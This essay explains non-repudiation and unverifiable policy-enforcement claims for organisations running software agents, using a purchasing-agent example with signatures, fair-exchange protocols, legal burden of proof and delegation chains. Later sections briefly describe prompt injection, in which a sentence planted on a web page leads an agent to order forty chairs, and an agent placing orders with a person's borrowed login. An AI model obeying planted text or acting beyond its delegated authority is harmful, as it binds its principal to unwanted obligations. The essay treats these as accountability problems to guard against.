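# Non-repudiation and unverified claims of policy enforcement by organisations that run autonomous software

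## What has to be proved, and to whom

When an organisation lets software act for it, outsiders may later need proof of what the software did, or proof that it followed the organisation's rules. An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone with little or no step-by-step human direction. Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that orders office supplies without a person approving each order. The company's rules allow the agent to order only from approved suppliers and to spend no more than €5,000 per order. Outsiders may dispute what the agent ordered or, separately, whether it followed those rules.

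In March the agent orders forty chairs from an approved supplier for €4,800. The supplier delivers them and sends an invoice, but the company refuses to pay, saying that nobody there ordered chairs and that the message must have come from someone else. The supplier now has to convince a court that the order came from the company's agent. Non-repudiation would help the supplier. It means that a party cannot credibly deny an act or statement, because others hold evidence that a third party can check. In law, the term also concerns the validity of the contract behind the signature.

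The other dispute begins when a regulator asks whether the spending cap works. The company answers that it blocked every order above €5,000 from January to March, and sends the log in which its own system recorded each request and its outcome. Of the 640 entries, nine are for more than €5,000, and all nine are marked "blocked". The log is consistent with the company's answer, but it would look the same if someone had switched the check off and a tenth order, for €7,200, had gone through without being logged.

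The company's answer is an enforcement claim, a statement that an organisation applied a given policy to all the actions the policy covers. The company is the claimant because it makes the claim.

The company that will not pay for the chairs denies something it did. A genuine order is evidence against the company, so the supplier has every reason to keep it, and one such order is enough. The company that writes to the regulator asserts something it may not have done, and supports the claim with a log it wrote itself. No single entry in that log can be enough, because the claim covers every order in three months. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a rule for judging claims that every action met a policy. One authenticated violation contradicts such a claim, but to support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope,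 and then has to find that each one conformed.

Current work on agents does not always separate the two problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry two questions under the heading of auditing and non-repudiation: how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to ensure non-repudiation for those actions and tie them back to a human authorisation. Neither question covers how an outsider could tell that a rule had been applied to every action. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of what agents do, comes closer by separating knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that actions stayed within authorised bounds. The supplier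 of the chairs needs the proof for third parties, while the regulator needs to verify that actions stayed within bounds, which requires first knowing what happened.

### The parties, and what each can see

The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, here the company. The operator runs the agent and the machines it needs, and may be the company's own IT department or a software vendor. If a vendor runs the agent, the company may be in the same position as the regulator, with only the vendor's log as evidence. The counterparty is the other party to a transaction, here a supplier, which may have an agent of its own. The verifier is whoever must decide whether a claim is true, such as a customer, auditor, regulator or court.

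| Party | In the example | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company | Its own instructions, invoices and bank statements; the log, if it runs the agent itself or the operator shares it |
| Agent | The purchasing software | The task, the suppliers' offers and replies, and whatever else the operator connects to it |
| Operator | The IT department or a vendor | The agent, the rules, the log and usually the signing keys, all of which it can also change |
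| Counterparty | A supplier | The orders it received and its own deliveries and payments; nothing about orders to other suppliers |
| Verifier | A court or regulator | What the others hand over |

A blocked order never leaves the company, so no supplier can confirm that the company blocked it. An order that got past the cap reached a supplier, who holds a document that would refute the company's claim. But the supplier has probably never heard of the cap, and the regulator does not know which supplier to ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the general problem. Each organisation can log what its own agents do, but the records stay inside that organisation, and nobody can combine them unless the organisations have built a way to do so.

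Even one firm may have several records with different writers. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm states that a person approves every such email. The agent writes one log. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, writes another, and the mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, writes a third. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to a press address. Its own log contains a chat window confirmation that looks like approval. The gateway's log confirms the delivery, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission covering the email. Zhao concludes that this one email contradicts the firm's claim for March.

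Comparing the three logs reveals when the agent's record is misleading. It is less effective against a dishonest firm, because the firm's departments produce all three logs and, in the case described, no outsider holds even a fingerprint of the agent's log.

### Policy, enforcement point and log

A policy is a rule that defines which actions are allowed, in a stated version and for a stated period. Version 3 of the company's policy, in force from 1 January, might allow orders only from approved suppliers and only up to €5,000 each. An enforcement point is the component that checks each action against the policy and allows or blocks it. If the agent tries to order a printer for €7,200, the enforcement point blocks the order before it goes out because the price exceeds €5,000. An enforcement point can also control access to data. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture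 for agents that deal with each other across organisations, in which a monitor at the receiving organisation lets a visiting agent read records but never write them.

An enforcement point can only stop actions that pass through it, and it can only apply the limit it has been given. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, notices during several days of negotiation that the figure should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The company enforced the old limit but not the new one, so no one can determine whether it complied with its policy without knowing which version was in force.

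A log is a list of records that a system adds to as events occur. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), another design of this kind, the system checks each proposed action against a written policy and adds every decision to a log. What goes into an entry varies. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* lists the requesting agent's identity, the model that acted, the time, the tool called, and a fingerprint of the details passed to the tool. For the printer, a useful entry would also give the policy version and the outcome: purchasing agent, 4 March, 10:02, place order, €7,200, version 3, blocked. Without special measures, a log is an ordinary file, and whoever controls the machine can add, change or delete entries.

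### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lists two properties a good hash function should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, and infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one order or a year of them. Changing €4,800 to €4,900 in the order for chairs would produce an entirely different hash. A supplier that had kept only the hash could therefore check later whether the document the company produces in court is the one the company sent.

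In the proposal just described, hashes also let an auditor check a log entry against a document without the log revealing the document's contents. This protection is weaker for short, predictable data, because someone who suspects a particular supplier and amount can hash that guess and compare the result with the logged hash.

A key pair consists of two linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner may give to anyone. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The company would keep its private key on its own server and send the public key to its suppliers.

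A digital signature puts the two together. In most of the schemes NIST approves, the signer hashes the message M and then applies the private key to the result:

σ = Sign(private key, Hash(M))

The recipient runs a verification procedure on the message, the signature σ and the public key, and the procedure returns yes or no. It returns no if the supplier alters €4,800 to €8,400 after the company has signed, or if a stranger without the private key tries to sign an order in the company's name.

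A public key is only a number and doesn't show who owns it. NIST points out that anyone can make a key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. To link a key to its owner, a trusted party known as a certification authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to that owner. The supplier checks the certificate to confirm that the key is the company's, and then uses the key to check the signature on the order.

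With these tools, the supplier of the chairs can give the court the order, the signature and the certificate. The company can then no longer credibly claim that a stranger sent the message, unless it can show that someone stole the key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* likewise says that an agent cannot later deny a logged action as long as the organisation's signing key has not been stolen.

The signature is also limited evidence of what the people behind the agent intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation, which proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a human understood and intended the specific result. The first is achievable today, but the second is an open problem because a person approves only a general task ("restock the office"), and the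 probabilistic reasoning by which the model gets from that task to an order for forty chairs leaves no cryptographic record. The supplier can prove that the company's key signed the order, but cannot prove with the signature alone that anyone at the company wanted the chairs. Whether that affects the company's obligation to pay is a question of law.

### What a signature on the company's report settles

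Suppose the company now signs its report to the regulator, including the log. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a project page on the standard, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. This assurance does not cover whether the information is true. Reid and colleagues likewise write that, in logs organisations sign for one another, a signature "does not prove the action happened" and records only that the signer committed to the accuracy of the entry.

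That commitment is useful if the order for €7,200 comes to light next year, because the regulator will then hold a false statement that the company cannot deny making. However, the signature does not help the regulator discover the order.

The mathematics makes the reason easy to see. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, deal with a similar worry, that researchers may report results their programs never produced. In their scheme an observer records a run of the program as R, and a separate service signs the hash of R. They then require that for any forged record R* with signature σ*,

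Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, both practically zero. A false record passes the check only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the hash function. But the bound depends on who holds the key. Keita and Homan insist that the author of the results must not hold it, because he could then produce any attestation he liked.

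The purchasing company holds its key, so it can prepare a log R* that omits the €7,200 order, sign it, and send it to the regulator. Verification will succeed, as designed, because the signature is genuine, even though the report is false. An enforcement claim supported only by records that the claimant wrote and controls is a self-report.

Signing every entry separately, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes, does not change this if the organisation signs with its own key. The signatures will reveal edits by an intruder who lacks the key, but not edits by the company, which can sign a replacement entry as easily as it signed the original. The company can also avoid detection by leaving the order for €7,200 out of the log from the start.

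## What non-repudiation means in cryptography and in law

The supplier of the forty chairs wants its signed order to settle the matter. Cryptographers and lawyers both call this non-repudiation, but they mean different things by it. In cryptography, the word describes evidence that the supplier can keep and show to others. Lawyers start from the position that the company may contest any signature, and then ask who has to prove what.

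The cryptographic meaning comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 13888. The current edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), describes a service that produces, keeps and checks evidence about a claimed event so that people can resolve disputes over whether it occurred. Deciding those disputes is outside the standard's scope. The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation* (2009), notes that evidence may not prove anything by itself but can contribute to a proof.

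The kind of evidence depends on what someone might falsely deny. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes a list of eight kinds from a draft ISO guide. Some involve a delivery authority, an organisation that both sides trust to carry messages.

| Evidence of | What it shows | In the order for chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Who is responsible for approving the content | The company approved an order for forty chairs at €4,800 |
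| Sending | Who sent the message | The company sent the order |
| Origin | Approval and sending together | The company approved the order and sent it |
| Submission | A delivery authority accepted the message for transmission | An ordering platform accepted the order from the company |
| Transport | The delivery authority gave the message to the intended recipient | The platform put the order in the supplier's inbox |
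| Receipt | The recipient received the message | The supplier has the order |
| Knowledge | The recipient recognised the content | The supplier recognised it as an order for forty chairs |
| Delivery | Receipt and knowledge together | The supplier has the order and recognised what it was |

The 2009 and 2020 editions list "creation" where the draft has "approval". The published guide, *Guidelines for the use and management of Trusted Third Party services* (2002), attributes both terms to the 1997 edition of the standard.

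All eight kinds concern something that happened. Although the standard's stated goal includes disputes about whether an event did not occur, none of the eight would show the regulator that no order above €5,000 left the company. The monitoring authority comes closest. The 2009 edition defines it as a trusted third party that monitors events and provides evidence about them.

### Convincing the recipient and convincing a judge

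Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with non-repudiation. The 2009 edition defines all three, using older ISO definitions.

Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authorisation. The order has integrity if it still reads €4,800, whoever wrote it. Authentication of origin means corroborating that data came from the claimed source. The supplier could do that by telephoning the company's purchasing department, but the call would give it no evidence to show a court. Accountability means that people can trace an action to the one party responsible for it. The company may have this internally, in a log that links each order to an agent or employee, but the supplier can't see the log. Non-repudiation requires evidence that the other side, here the supplier, holds and a third party can check.

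A shared-key authentication code shows why this is a separate requirement. Suppose the company and the supplier share a secret key k that nobody else knows. The company sends its order M together with a short code t:

t = MAC(k, M)

MAC stands for message authentication code. Anyone who has k can compute the code quickly, but nobody without k can feasibly compute the right code for a new message, even after seeing the codes for many others. The supplier computes MAC(k, M) itself and gets t. Only the supplier and the company could have produced t, and the supplier knows that it did not write the order, so it concludes that the company did. This check gives the supplier both integrity and authentication.

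A judge cannot draw the same conclusion, because the supplier could have written its own message M\*, for 400 chairs at €48,000, and computed t\* = MAC(k, M\*). The forged pair would pass the same check. A valid code therefore shows only that either the company or the supplier wrote the message, and does not settle their dispute about which one did.

One remedy is to keep the key from both of them. In what the 2009 edition calls a secure envelope, a trusted third party computes the code with a key that only it knows, and later checks the code itself. Another remedy is a digital signature, which the supplier can check with the company's public key but cannot create. The standard still requires a trusted third party, either to certify the public key or to make the signature.

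### When one side gets its evidence first

A signed order protects the supplier, but the company may need protection too. Suppose the supplier's offer of €120 per chair expires on Friday, and the company's agent sends a signed order that morning. If chair prices fall the following week, the supplier can hold the company to the order, but if they rise, it can claim that the order never arrived. The company therefore wants a signed receipt. But the supplier does not want to sign one before it has the order, because the company could then keep the receipt and never send the order. Whichever party gets its evidence first can end the exchange without giving the other party any.

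*A fair non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1996) proposed a way around this that uses a trusted third party but is designed to keep that party's role small. The company sends the order encrypted, collects a receipt, and only then releases the key.

Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, set out the steps. Let A be the company, B the supplier and T the third party. The company picks a key K and encrypts the order M with it, which gives the ciphertext C. It also picks a label L that ties together all the messages of this one exchange. S_A(...) stands for A's signature on whatever is in the brackets. Leaving out some routine fields, the messages are:

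1. A → B: L, C, NRO, where NRO = S_A(B, L, C)
2. B → A: L, NRR, where NRR = S_B(A, L, C)
3. A → T: L, K, sub, where sub = S_A(B, L, K)
4. T → B: L, K, con, where con = S_T(A, B, L, K)
5. T → A: L, K, con

In message 1 the company commits itself to the ciphertext. The supplier can check the signature but cannot read the order. If the supplier stops here, it has the company's signature on unreadable data, which it cannot use to enforce an order for chairs.

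Message 2 is the supplier's receipt for the ciphertext. If the company stops here, it cannot prove that the supplier received an order for chairs, because the receipt covers only unreadable data. The company also needs proof that the key was available to the supplier, which only the third party can provide.

So the company sends the key to the third party in message 3. The third party checks the company's signature, signs a confirmation (con) and publishes it with the key in a directory. The two sides fetch the confirmation in messages 4 and 5, in either order. The supplier can then decrypt the order.

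If the company later denies having sent the order, the supplier gives a judge M, C, K, L, NRO and con. The judge checks the two signatures and checks that decrypting C with K produces M. If the supplier denies having received the order, the company presents the same items with NRR in place of NRO. Both cases depend on the same confirmation, and the third party ensures that the company cannot obtain it without also making the key available to the supplier. The third party never handles the order, but anyone who intercepted the ciphertext could read the order with the published key. Kim and colleagues add a step that keeps the key from everyone except the recipient.

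Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked the design with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Their model covers every possible history of a network on which messages can get lost and either side can quit at any point. They proved that the supplier can hold NRO and con only if the company sent the ciphertext and lodged the key. The company's guarantee is weaker, because its evidence shows that the supplier received the ciphertext and could have fetched the key, but not that the supplier fetched it. Under the standard, this does not count as evidence of knowledge.

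Timing is another weakness. Suppose the supplier signs the receipt, hears nothing for three weeks and deletes the ciphertext. If the company then lodges the key, it has complete proof that the supplier received an order that the supplier can no longer read. A deadline for publishing the key helps, but the company could lodge the key just before the deadline and disrupt the supplier's connection until the directory removes it. Kim and colleagues therefore let the supplier write an earlier deadline of its own into the receipt. The receipt counts only if

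t₀ < t₁ < t₂

where t₀ is the time the third party published the key, t₁ the supplier's deadline and t₂ the time until which the key stays available. The gap between t₁ and t₂ gives the supplier time to fetch the key, provided that everyone's clocks agree. Even this version had a flaw. Petropoulos and Kotzanikolaou, in *Some more Improvements on a fair non-repudiation protocol*, described how a misbehaving sender could degrade both the original protocol and the amended one, or even deny the service altogether.

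*Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a later variant in which the two sides involve the third party only when one of them fails to get the evidence it expects. All these designs work only if each side needs something from the other. In the dispute over the spending cap, the company needs nothing from a supplier to block an order, so there is no exchange to make fair.

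### The right to contest a signature

McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a professor of data communications, describe a legal tradition in which an alleged signatory can always repudiate a signature. The company could say that the signature on the order is a forgery, or admit that it is genuine but argue that someone obtained it through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct (taking unfair advantage of a weaker party).

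If the company denies the signature, the supplier normally has to prove that it is the company's. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. The traditional precaution is to have an independent adult watch the person sign. This makes it much harder to claim forgery later, though the signatory can still raise the other grounds.

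A digital signature has no equivalent of the witness. The certification authority vouches for the link between a key and its owner but takes no part in the signing. The supplier checks the signature afterwards, which establishes only that someone used the private key matching the certificate.

Procedure can weaken the general rule in practice. Mason (2003), in *The evidential issues relating to electronic signatures I*, points out that in English civil litigation, a party admits the authenticity of a document disclosed to it unless it serves notice that it wants the document proved at trial. The company would therefore have to serve notice to dispute the order's authenticity. The United Kingdom's Electronic Communications Act 2000 makes an electronic signature, and a statement certifying it, admissible as evidence of authenticity. The supplier can then put the signature before the court,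 but the court still has to decide how much it proves.

### The charge that cryptography reverses the burden of proof

McCullagh and Caelli argue that the technical meaning of non-repudiation takes away the right to contest a signature. If a valid signature counts as proof against the key's owner, the owner has to show that someone else signed. On a stricter version, the owner cannot contest the signature at all. One definition they criticise, from a 1991 security handbook that Caelli co-wrote, requires an authentication that nobody can later refute. Another, from an expert group that advised the Australian government in 1998, is that non-repudiation "prevents an individual or entity from denying" an action.

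McCullagh and Caelli are just as sceptical of the non-repudiation bit in digital certificates, and find it hard to accept that a single binary digit could establish so much. A certificate's issuer can set this bit to mark a key as suitable for non-repudiation services.

The charge fits these definitions better than the ISO standard. In the standard's 2009 edition, each service that addresses denials guards against *false* denials, and the standard leaves it to others to decide whether the company's denial is false. The danger is that legislators adopt the stronger wording, as McCullagh and Caelli believe happened in Article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the Model Law as a template for national legislation.

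Article 13 sets out when the recipient may treat a message as coming from its apparent sender. Under paragraph 3(a), the recipient may do so if it properly applied a checking procedure that the sender had already agreed to. The recipient loses this protection once the sender has told it that the message is not genuine and it has had reasonable time to act. McCullagh and Caelli read the article as putting the burden of proving forgery on the signatory.

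On its wording, paragraph 3(a) is narrower than that, because it only helps a supplier that agreed a procedure with the company. It is also harsher on the company, because such a supplier may act on the message until it receives notice, so later proof of forgery might not help the company. Another paragraph attributes messages sent by an automated system to whoever had it programmed, which is relevant to software agents.

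Australia made the opposite choice. Under section 15 of its Electronic Transactions Act 1999, as McCullagh and Caelli explain, a message binds the apparent sender only if that person in fact authorised it. The supplier would keep the burden of proof, as with a paper order. The expert group whose definition they criticise had rejected Article 13 because it held that electronic commerce should not have different rules from paper. Although the group's 1998 report defined non-repudiation as preventing denial, it advised the government to preserve the right to deny.

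### A stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the company's signing key on 10 March. McCullagh and Caelli describe how a malicious program hidden in a document could find a key file, send it to an attacker and delete the traces. On 12 March the thief uses the key to order forty chairs in the company's name, for delivery to a rented warehouse. The supplier finds the signature and certificate valid and ships the chairs, but the company refuses to pay.

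Let V be the event that the signature passes the check. Then

Pr(V | the company signed) = Pr(V | the thief signed) = 1

Pr(V | someone without the key signed) ≈ 0

The signature almost rules out an outsider without the key. But V is equally likely whether the company or the thief signed, so it doesn't help a court choose between them. The court needs other evidence, such as where the chairs went and how well the company protected its server. Mason also concludes that the technology can show to a high degree of probability that someone attached a signature, but not who. The inference that it was the key's owner is weaker if the computer had little or no security.

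Under the strict technical definition, the company cannot deny the order, even though its denial is true. That result is wrong, and McCullagh and Caelli reject the technical meaning because it ignores theft. Under the traditional rule, the supplier has to prove that the company authorised the order. The supplier can't do this, so it loses the chairs and the money. Under Article 13, the supplier could treat the order as the company's if the supplier and the company had agreed on the signature check beforehand, because no warning had arrived by the time the supplier shipped the chairs.

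The traditional rule can also produce an unjust result. A company that regrets a genuine order could falsely claim that someone stole its key, and the supplier would have the same evidence as if the theft were real. If neither side can show who used the key, the party with the burden of proof bears the loss.

Dates help only partly. After discovering the theft on 15 March, the company can have its certificate revoked, so that suppliers know to reject later signatures. The thief could still backdate an order to 14 March. The standard therefore allows for a trusted time-stamp, in which an outside authority records when a piece of data existed. This would expose an order dated 14 March that the thief created on 16 March. It would not help with the order of 12 March, because the thief signed it that day, before anyone knew about the theft.

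McCullagh and Caelli conclude that Article 13 and the common-law rule work only if the signing takes place on a trusted system. They propose that independent evaluators examine signing equipment, including its source code, to at least level E3 of the European evaluation criteria then in use. They argue that the recipient could then fairly carry the burden of proof, as it does for paper signatures.

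Such an evaluation would give the supplier better evidence than a signature alone, because it makes theft of the key less likely. It does not fully replace a witness, because the evaluators examine the equipment before anyone uses it and do not see who operates it on 12 March. McCullagh and Caelli overstate the protection when they write that these features ensure that nobody has stolen the key.

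### Separating the two meanings, and shifting the burden on purpose

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, later separated the two meanings in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). The glossary uses "technical non-repudiation" for the assurance that a signature verified with a public key must have been made with the matching private key. "Legal non-repudiation" is how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that private key. The glossary adds that a non-repudiation service supplies evidence for use in a dispute but does not stop anyone from repudiating a message. Technical non-repudiation is complete for the order of 12 March, but legal non-repudiation is weak because the thief had a copy of the key.

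*The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, supports this caution but argues that even the legal definition is too narrow. A person who had sole control of the key may still escape the contract because of duress, drunkenness, a mistake, or a law that makes the transaction illegal. According to the column, nobody can build non-repudiation into a system from the outset, because the term applies only after a court has held the signatory to the document.

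McCullagh and Caelli treat the reversed burden as a product of confusion. A defender of such rules can reply that legislators sometimes shift the burden deliberately. McCullagh and Caelli themselves mention tax cases, in which the taxpayer commonly has to prove the facts because the taxpayer is better placed to do so. The same reasoning could apply to signatures, because the company decides where to store its key and who can use it, while the supplier cannot see inside the company's systems.

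Canadian law follows this approach for "secure electronic signatures", presuming that the apparent signatory signed. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 went further. If a signature came from an approved system, the act presumed that the person named in the certificate intended to be bound by the document. Critics objected that many computer users could lose control of their systems without knowing it. Slaw illustrates this fear with an imagined headline about a grandmother who chooses a weak password and loses her house. Utah later repealed the act.

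The European Union's rules are a less direct example. Its directive on electronic signatures gave those that met certain technical requirements the same legal standing as handwritten ones. Equal standing does not in itself move the burden, since people can contest handwritten signatures too. A 2014 regulation, which replaced the directive in 2016, keeps this equivalence for qualified signatures, which require a certified device and an approved certificate issuer. For qualified electronic seals, the counterpart for organisations, the regulation also creates a presumption that the data came from the named organisation and that nobody has altered it. As with any signature, a seal on the purchasing company's log would not show that the log was complete.

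Rules of this kind usually apply only if the signature meets certain conditions, and showing that it does can require proof of the fact originally in dispute. UNCITRAL's later Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001) treats a signature as reliable if, among other things, only the signatory controlled the signing key at the time of signing. That is the fact in dispute over the order of 12 March, and Slaw raises the question of how the party relying on the signature could prove it.

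## Who is bound when software acts for an organisation

A company might disown an order that carries its valid signature even if nobody stole the signing key. A software purchasing agent needs access to the key to order chairs without a person's approval, so it can also sign an order the company didn't want.

Suppose the company tells its agent to replace ten broken chairs, and the supplier receives a signed order for forty. The agent may have misunderstood the task. The vendor that operates the agent may have changed its instructions or used the key directly. Or an outsider may have hidden a sentence in a web page saying that the office needs forty chairs, and the agent read it and treated it as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. As with the stolen key, the signature alone would not show which of these happened.

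*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that a key signed from proof that a person intended the result, and concludes that more cryptography cannot close the gap between them. It identifies two remedies, which are to have a person approve consequential actions or to use formal methods to prove that whatever the agent does must fall within the original instruction. Such a proof needs an instruction precise enough to check, such as "approved suppliers only, at most €5,000 per order" rather than "restock the office". The company can put the precise part of its instruction in writing, in a form that a supplier can verify.

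### A chain of signed permissions

The company may authorise an office manager, who then authorises the purchasing agent. The agent may hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a second program that it starts for a particular task. A delegation chain records each step in a signed link.

| Signer | Recipient | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Office manager | Office goods from approved suppliers, up to €10,000 per order | 31 December |
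| Office manager | Purchasing agent | Office goods from approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per order | 30 June |
| Purchasing agent | Sub-agent | Furniture from approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per order | 31 March |

Written out, link number i is

Lᵢ = Sign(kᵢ₋₁; Kᵢ, Sᵢ, eᵢ)

where kᵢ₋₁ is the private key of whoever gives the permission, Kᵢ the public key of whoever receives it, Sᵢ the scope and eᵢ the expiry date. No link may grant more than its signer received, so for every link after the company's own,

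Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ and eᵢ ≤ eᵢ₋₁

On 5 March the sub-agent orders forty chairs for €4,800 and attaches the chain. The supplier uses the public key in the company's certificate to check the link to the manager. That link contains the manager's public key, which the supplier uses to check the link to the agent, and so on down to the signature on the order. The supplier then compares the order with the scopes. The order is for furniture, the supplier is on the approved list, €4,800 is below every limit, and no link has expired. The order therefore binds the company. It does not bind the manager personally, because he was acting for the company, and it cannot bind either program, because software is not a legal person.

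The next day the sub-agent orders twelve desks for €7,200. As before, every signature is valid, but the price exceeds the €5,000 limit that the manager set for the agent. The manager's own limit is €10,000, so he could have placed the order himself, but he did not pass that authority on. Under ordinary agency law, the order does not bind the company, because the supplier could see the agent's limit. It does not bind the manager either, so a supplier that ships the desks anyway may have nobody to charge. The company becomes bound if it ratifies the order, for example by keeping and using the desks.

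The result may also differ if the company never showed the supplier the chain, because a limit that suppliers can't read protects the company much less than one they can. If the company had paid for several earlier orders of this size without complaint, the supplier could argue that this conduct made the agent appear to have authority.

Suppose the purchasing agent had signed a link giving its sub-agent a limit of €8,000. The supplier should reject that link, because the agent's own limit was €5,000. Some formats make the mistake harmless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes Biscuit tokens, in which each holder can add a block of conditions before passing the token on. An added block can only narrow the permissions, so one that mentioned €8,000 would leave the €5,000 limit in place. In another scheme, HDP, the issuer records the human authorisation at the start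 of a session and each agent adds a signed step. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can then check the chain offline.

Offline checks are convenient but can miss a withdrawal of authority. If the company dismisses the manager on 10 March, a supplier that checks only the chain will accept the sub-agent's orders until 31 March. Earlier expiry dates reduce this risk but require more frequent renewals.

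A limit per order leaves another gap. The sub-agent could buy the same twelve desks in two orders of six, with each order totalling €3,600. Both orders would pass, and the company would owe €7,200. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total across orders, and neither supplier can do that if the orders go to different suppliers.

The chain also does not show who caused an order within its scope. The sub-agent's key sits on the operator's machines, so a dishonest vendor could use it to order forty unwanted chairs. An outsider could cause the same order by planting the right sentence where the sub-agent would read it. If the supplier was not involved, the company would probably have to pay the supplier and then seek compensation from the vendor or the outsider. If the supplier planted the sentence on its own product page, the company could contest the order as fraud.

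### When the agent borrows a person's identity

The calculation for the desks assumed that the agent had its own key. Suppose instead that the manager gives the agent his login to save time. The link with the €5,000 limit disappears, and the supplier sees an order from the manager, who may spend €10,000. The order for €7,200 now passes every check, and the company will find it hard to show that the manager did not place it.

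The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, warned in a submission to NIST that an agent using a person's credentials is indistinguishable from that person in every audit log, so investigators cannot establish which of them took an unauthorised action. Its members report seeing agents use credentials this way at private equity firms, where AI assistants log in to document stores and email.

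NIST heard similar concerns when it consulted on its concept paper. Besides their two questions on auditing and non-repudiation, Booth and colleagues had asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how delegation "on behalf of" someone should work, and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve something. A delegation chain is meant to answer these questions. The paper concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves for later the harder case of external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unfamiliar company's agent placing an order with a supplier.

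The consultation ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that it drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told an industry conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that the larger group preferred extensions. NIST will begin with baseline requirements, including identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated what. It has also decided to cover consumer uses.

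NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on the comments, describes the problems more specifically. Shared credentials leave a gap in accountability, which matters most where non-repudiation is a core requirement, as in financial transactions. Agents that run under a local user's account undermine non-repudiation because they can act without that user's full understanding or consent. Many deployments also rely on long-lived access tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them. A delegation chain like the one above avoids this last problem because each link names the recipient's key and the recipient has to sign with it.

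The post also warns about human approval, one of the two remedies for the gap between a signature and an intention. People who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and their approval then proves little. The purchasing agent's log for January to March had 640 entries, about ten per working day. A manager who had to approve each one might well stop checking whether an order was for ten chairs or forty.

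In October NIST followed up with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that existing standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. The wording about the record is also weaker than an outsider would want. If the operator can still alter the record, it helps the company supervise its software but gives the supplier very little reliable evidence.

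### Proving what each agent did

Keita and Homan set a stricter requirement, under which the operator cannot rewrite the record either. They call it agent non-repudiation. The definition starts with a designation D, a rule that selects the actions an agent must account for, such as calls to tools, messages and the launching of sub-agents. For every action xₖ that an agent carries out with D(xₖ) = 1, the record must contain an entry that binds together

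- αₖ, the identity of the agent that performed the action
- (ιₖ, ωₖ), the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the position of xₖ in the order of the session

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter what the record contains without a verifier rejecting it and locating the altered entry. Keita and Homan derive three guarantees from this: nobody can deny that the action took place or that this agent performed it (existence), claim different inputs or outputs (content), or move the action to another point in the session (order).

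The record for the forty chairs might contain three entries: the purchasing agent starts the sub-agent, the sub-agent reads the supplier's product page, and the sub-agent sends the order. If the page contained a planted sentence, the content guarantee prevents the company or its vendor from later substituting a clean version of the page. The order guarantee shows that the sub-agent read the sentence before it ordered the chairs. This is useful evidence of prompt injection that a signature on the order alone would not provide. It is not proof, because the sub-agent might have ordered forty chairs without the sentence. Running the agent again would not settle the point either, because an agent's outputs can differ from run to run. For the same reason, Keita and Homan limit the content guarantee to what the system logged at the time.

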